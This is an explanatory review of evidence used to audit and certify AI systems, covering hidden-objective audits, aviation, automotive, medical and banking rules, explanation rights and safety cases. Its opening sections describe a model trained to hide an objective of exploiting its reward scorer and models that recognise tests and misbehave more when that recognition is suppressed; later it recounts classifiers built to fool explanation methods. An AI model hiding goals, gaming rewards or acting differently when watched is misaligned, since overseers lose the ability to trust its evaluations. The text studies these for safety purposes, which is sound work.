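*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) compared different kinds of access more directly. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

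This is good evidence that wider access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much access to the weights contributed. The successful teams also searched the training data and used behavioural tests, and an experiment with only four teams and one model can't separate the benefit of each method. The teams also had an advantage over real auditors because they knew there was something to find.

### Models that can recognise a test

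Behavioural testing assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Some language models can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort conversations into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one, though it won't necessarily do so.

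Such a model would resemble f′, with v equal to 0 in every test and 1 in real use. Testers could not just set v to 1, because v would stand for any clue that reveals a test, such as an invented company or an implausibly convenient chance to cheat. They can make tests more realistic or study samples of real conversations, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

Access to a model's internals can also improve behavioural tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that its researchers found internal representations related to recognising tests and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so the ordinary results had been somewhat too favourable. Partial knowledge of the model's internals was enough to run a better test, although the researchers could not be certain that suppressing those representations changed nothing else.

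## What do regulators and standards bodies accept as evidence?

Regulators approve opaque systems based mainly on specifications, test results and monitoring plans, and usually treat explanations only as supporting evidence. The main exception is the law on decisions about individuals, such as refusals of credit, which in the EU gives people a right to an explanation.

### Aviation

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. Companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. It covers systems that assist people and systems that share tasks with them under human oversight.

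The paper's central idea is learning assurance, a planned set of steps for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. In conventional development, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, which they draw as a V. A trained model has no readable design at the bottom of the V, so EASA adds a second one for data and training. The resulting W has roughly these steps:

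1. Define the function, the operational design domain and the data it calls for.
2. Collect, label and check the data, keeping test data separate.
3. Train the model and verify its performance, robustness and ability to generalise.
4. Convert it to the version that will run on the aircraft, and verify that version too.
5. Check the verification itself, including whether it covered the whole domain.

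The fourth step matters because rounding or a change of hardware can alter a network's outputs. The fifth is the hardest. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Ten intervals for each of twelve conditions would produce a trillion cells, most of them without data.

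*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives. Formal proofs can fill only part of the gap.

EASA also commissioned a two-year project to find methods that applicants could use. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP* (2024), identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. They also warned that some measures used to bound a model's error on new data are negatively correlated with how well it generalises. When EASA published the Concept Paper, it was therefore asking for some evidence that nobody had a dependable way to produce.

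EASA deals with this by limiting where companies can use machine learning. Aviation software is graded by the consequences of failure, with level A for catastrophic failures and level B for hazardous ones. At first, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled data at either level. Models trained without labels may be used only at level D, where failures have minor consequences. These limits keep machine learning out of functions that must not fail more than once in a billion hours, which is sensible because testing can show little about such low rates.

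Approval also depends on the conditions of use. If a company moves an approved model to a different airport, it has to revisit the data and repeat much of the verification. If it changes only the hardware, it can keep the evidence about training but has to verify the implementation again.

The Concept Paper treats explanations for engineers separately from explanations for pilots. To find bias or unintended behaviour, engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detail about how the model works. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use immediately. EASA proposes judging this information by whether it is understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of detail. A saliency map that helps an engineer find a fault in a runway detector could be useless to a pilot ten seconds from landing.

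Only three of the nine objectives for engineers concern explanation in the usual sense. They cover who needs an explanation, what they need it for, and which methods will provide it. The other six concern confidence estimates, monitoring and recording. For example, the system must check that its inputs are still within its domain, and an airborne system's records must survive a crash. EASA also makes learning assurance a precondition, because it considers explaining a model impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

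The paper gives saliency maps and local approximations as illustrative examples of possible methods. An applicant could satisfy this wording by using guided backpropagation, which can produce maps that barely depend on the network's later layers. The final rules should therefore require evidence that the chosen method is faithful.

None of the rules specific to machine learning is final yet:

| Document | Status in early October 2026 |
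|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI | Published in November 2025; still a proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard | Draft |

EASA (2026) announced that Issue 3 would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that work without a person present. NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

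The joint standard has been delayed. In August 2025 its committee was aiming for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and use cases due in mid-2027. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) objects that neither the joint standard nor the EASA proposal has a test for whether the document governing an AI system is complete, a gap that may remain in the finished standard.

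EASA (2026) has suggested questions for other countries' aviation authorities to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and what the authority can review for itself. An authority with no AI specialists could start using these questions immediately.

### Road vehicles

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A pedestrian detector can fail with nothing broken, because snow covers the person's outline. Three newer documents deal with this kind of failure:

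| Document | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Identify conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously, then reduce the risk from known and unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and support them with evidence throughout its life |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Write a complete argument that an autonomous vehicle is safe, and have it independently assessed |

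ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. If test drives show that the braking system misses people carrying large mirrors, that scenario moves from unknown to known, and the developer can retrain the network or narrow the system's operating domain. The standard also requires the developer to argue that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough, which is hard to support because of the limits on counting rare failures.

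None of the three sets a general pass mark, such as a maximum number of missed pedestrians. The developer proposes its own and defends it. ISO/PAS 8800 includes explainability among the properties a developer should consider. Explanations such as heat maps can support the developer's defence, but they can't replace tests of the whole vehicle.

These are standards rather than laws, and US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has proposed the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, which would add federal oversight of automated vehicles, but only for companies that volunteer.

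### Medical devices and bank models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice in 2021. Several are ordinary rules of sound testing, such as keeping test data independent of training data and making sure both represent the intended patients. Another is that developers should assess how well the doctor and the model perform together. A company that follows this principle would have to find out whether its explanations help doctors, which most papers on explanation methods don't do.

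Retraining is a particular problem for medical approval because the retrained model may behave differently from the approved one. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time.

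For a network that reads chest X-rays, a plan might allow retraining for new scanners as long as the network still detects at least 95% of pneumonias on each type of scanner. The regulator is then approving a test that later models must pass, rather than one particular model. If the company tests every update on the same X-rays, however, it may gradually select networks that happen to do well on those X-rays. A plan should therefore set aside fresh test cases for later updates.

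Explanation has a more formal role in deciding which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. For other software, the condition gives companies an incentive to add explanations. But a doctor who sees only feature scores of uncertain accuracy has not reviewed the basis for the advice, and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation would defeat the purpose of the condition.

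In 2011, US bank supervisors issued SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk. They asked banks to document each model's purpose and limits, and to validate it by examining its design and assumptions, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The validators needed enough expertise and independence to challenge the model's developers. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that still emphasizes validation and monitoring but excludes generative AI.

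SR 11-7 also covered models bought from outside suppliers, who may not reveal the code. For these, it advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the outputs) and on comparisons with other models. Bank supervisors therefore accepted behavioural evidence for closed models before most of today's explanation methods existed.

### Laws that require reasons

US lenders have to tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on this rule describes two ways to identify these reasons when a lender uses a scoring formula. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

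An applicant can be compared with the average applicant or with the average of those who only just pass, and the two baselines can give different answers about what lowered the score. Suppose the formula is 2a − 3b + 1, a positive total means approval, and an applicant with a = 0 and b = 1 scores −2. If the average applicant has a = 1 and b = 1, the applicant's entire 2-point shortfall comes from a. If those who only just pass average a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the shortfall against them is 2.2 points, of which 1.8 come from b.

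| Compared with | Points lost on a | Points lost on b | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 0 | a |
| Applicants who just passed | 0.4 | 1.8 | b |

Each reason is correct for its baseline, and the lender may give either. With a non-linear model, the lender must first decide how to divide the score among the factors, which gives it even more freedom.

European law addresses the question through data-protection law and, more recently, the AI Act. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance et al., 2025) notes that the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, a data-protection law, both give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

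| Provision | Who benefits | What they can expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system | Enough transparency to interpret its output, with instructions stating its purpose, accuracy and known risks |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The same organisations, and people the system affects | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and security, with the accuracy figures stated in the instructions |
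| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on certain high-risk systems has harmed | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to certain automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved |

Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply to listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 covers decisions based on most of the same listed systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

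Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number, so standards bodies and courts will have to work out what that means for each use. It requires testing and disclosure, much like the rules in aviation and medicine. Article 13 is closer to a duty to explain, but the duty is to the organisation using the system. Instructions that give the system's error rates for different groups may do more to meet that duty than a heat map for each output.

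The data-protection right already applies, and the EU Court of Justice interpreted it on 27 February 2025 in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. She asked how the assessment worked.

The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

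The words "actually applied" effectively require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A plausible explanation that describes a surrogate's logic instead of the model's would not meet that requirement.

### Can post-hoc explanations satisfy these laws?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can't meet the law's transparency objectives when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. A developer looking for a bug wants a correct explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal has an interest in avoiding complaints and lawsuits, and it chooses the method, the baseline and the settings. Since many explanations are defensible, the bank can choose a convenient one without lying. In the credit example, a bank that wants to avoid discussing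 b can use all applicants as the baseline, which removes b from the explanation.

A customer who can't query the model can't check the explanation. An examiner with full access could check it but has little need for it, because they can test the model directly.

A dishonest company could go further and design a model to fool the explanation methods. In 2020, Slack and other researchers built classifiers that decided by race on real records but switched to harmless features when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations could then hide the discrimination.

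Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) considered whether post-hoc explanations can establish discrimination under EU law. Discrimination is direct when someone is treated less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Vale and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can be useful but cannot guarantee their findings, so nobody should rely on them alone to show that a model is fair.

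A zero score for sex in an explanation is weak evidence against direct or indirect discrimination, because the model may infer sex from working hours, or the explanation method may have missed the model's use of sex. For indirect discrimination, a court can compare the model's results for men and women. If a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of equally creditworthy women, the court can see the disadvantage without an explanation of the model, although the lender may still try to justify it.

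The theorems of Günther and colleagues count most against using explanations in audits, whose purpose is to learn about the model in general.

One reply is that the law doesn't require attributions. The bank can follow the court's suggestion about different personal data by querying the model. It could truthfully tell the applicant with a = 0 and b = 1 that raising a to just over 1 would have led to approval. A regulator can check that claim with one query, even if the model is closed.

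This answers the objection about accuracy but only part of the objection about choice. Lowering b to just under 1/3 would also have led to approval, and the bank can choose which change to mention. A regulator could limit that choice by fixing the questions in advance, for example by requiring lenders to report the smallest sufficient change in each factor the applicant can influence. That would suit the purpose of these laws better than requiring a particular explanation algorithm.

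Another reply is that a lender can avoid the problem by using a readable model. Article 86 also covers the whole decision, including the part played by staff, which a company can describe without any post-hoc method. Bordt and colleagues' argument is weaker when both sides want the truth, as when engineers debug their own system. But it does apply to certification, because under the EASA objectives the applicant, who wants approval, selects the explanation methods.

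Standards can help with terms and procedures. ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability intended partly for regulators and auditors who have to judge whether an explanation is sufficient. The specification can't remove the conflict of interest, so the auditor still needs independent access to the model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is meant to show how separate pieces of evidence combine and what each depends on. Companies in the nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries write safety cases, and UL 4600 requires one for autonomous vehicles.

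For the braking system, the main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on city streets within its domain. The supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would be that the network misses few enough pedestrians in every group, that the monitor detects conditions outside the domain, and that the driver can take over when warned. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim, such as a test set with no wheelchair users.

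Writing the argument out also shows how doubts add up. If the main claim depends on three supporting claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. A developer who reported only the strongest test result would hide this.

Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people writing it assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. They were collecting evidence to support that assumption. Anyone who writes a safety case for their own AI model could make the same mistake.

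Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write similar arguments. A general-purpose model has no narrow operational domain, so these usually address one type of harm at a time. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed four types of argument:

- the model is not capable of causing the harm
- safeguards would prevent it from doing so
- the model is trustworthy even though it could cause the harm
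- a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe

The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is the easiest to support with behavioural tests. If a model can't complete simplified versions of a cyberattack, it probably can't complete the real thing, provided that the testers got the best performance out of it. The argument fails once the model passes those tests. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, which need their own tests, or on the model's trustworthiness, which is much harder to show if the model may recognise when someone is testing it.

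Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies on published Risk Reports. That month, Anthropic also published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of organisations using it. The report combined behavioural tests with evidence about the model's internals and Anthropic's monitoring, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

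That conclusion is a judgement, and the evidence does not give a failure rate like those in aviation. The report is still more useful than a list of benchmark scores, because critics can identify which step of the argument they doubt. In 2025, METR, an independent research organisation, agreed with the overall assessment of risk in an earlier Anthropic report but disputed parts of its argument.

The largest difference from aviation is that an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its evidence justifies release, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an authority that can refuse approval. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds some outside scrutiny. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks of their most capable models are acceptable, and in many cases to have independent evaluators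 test those models.
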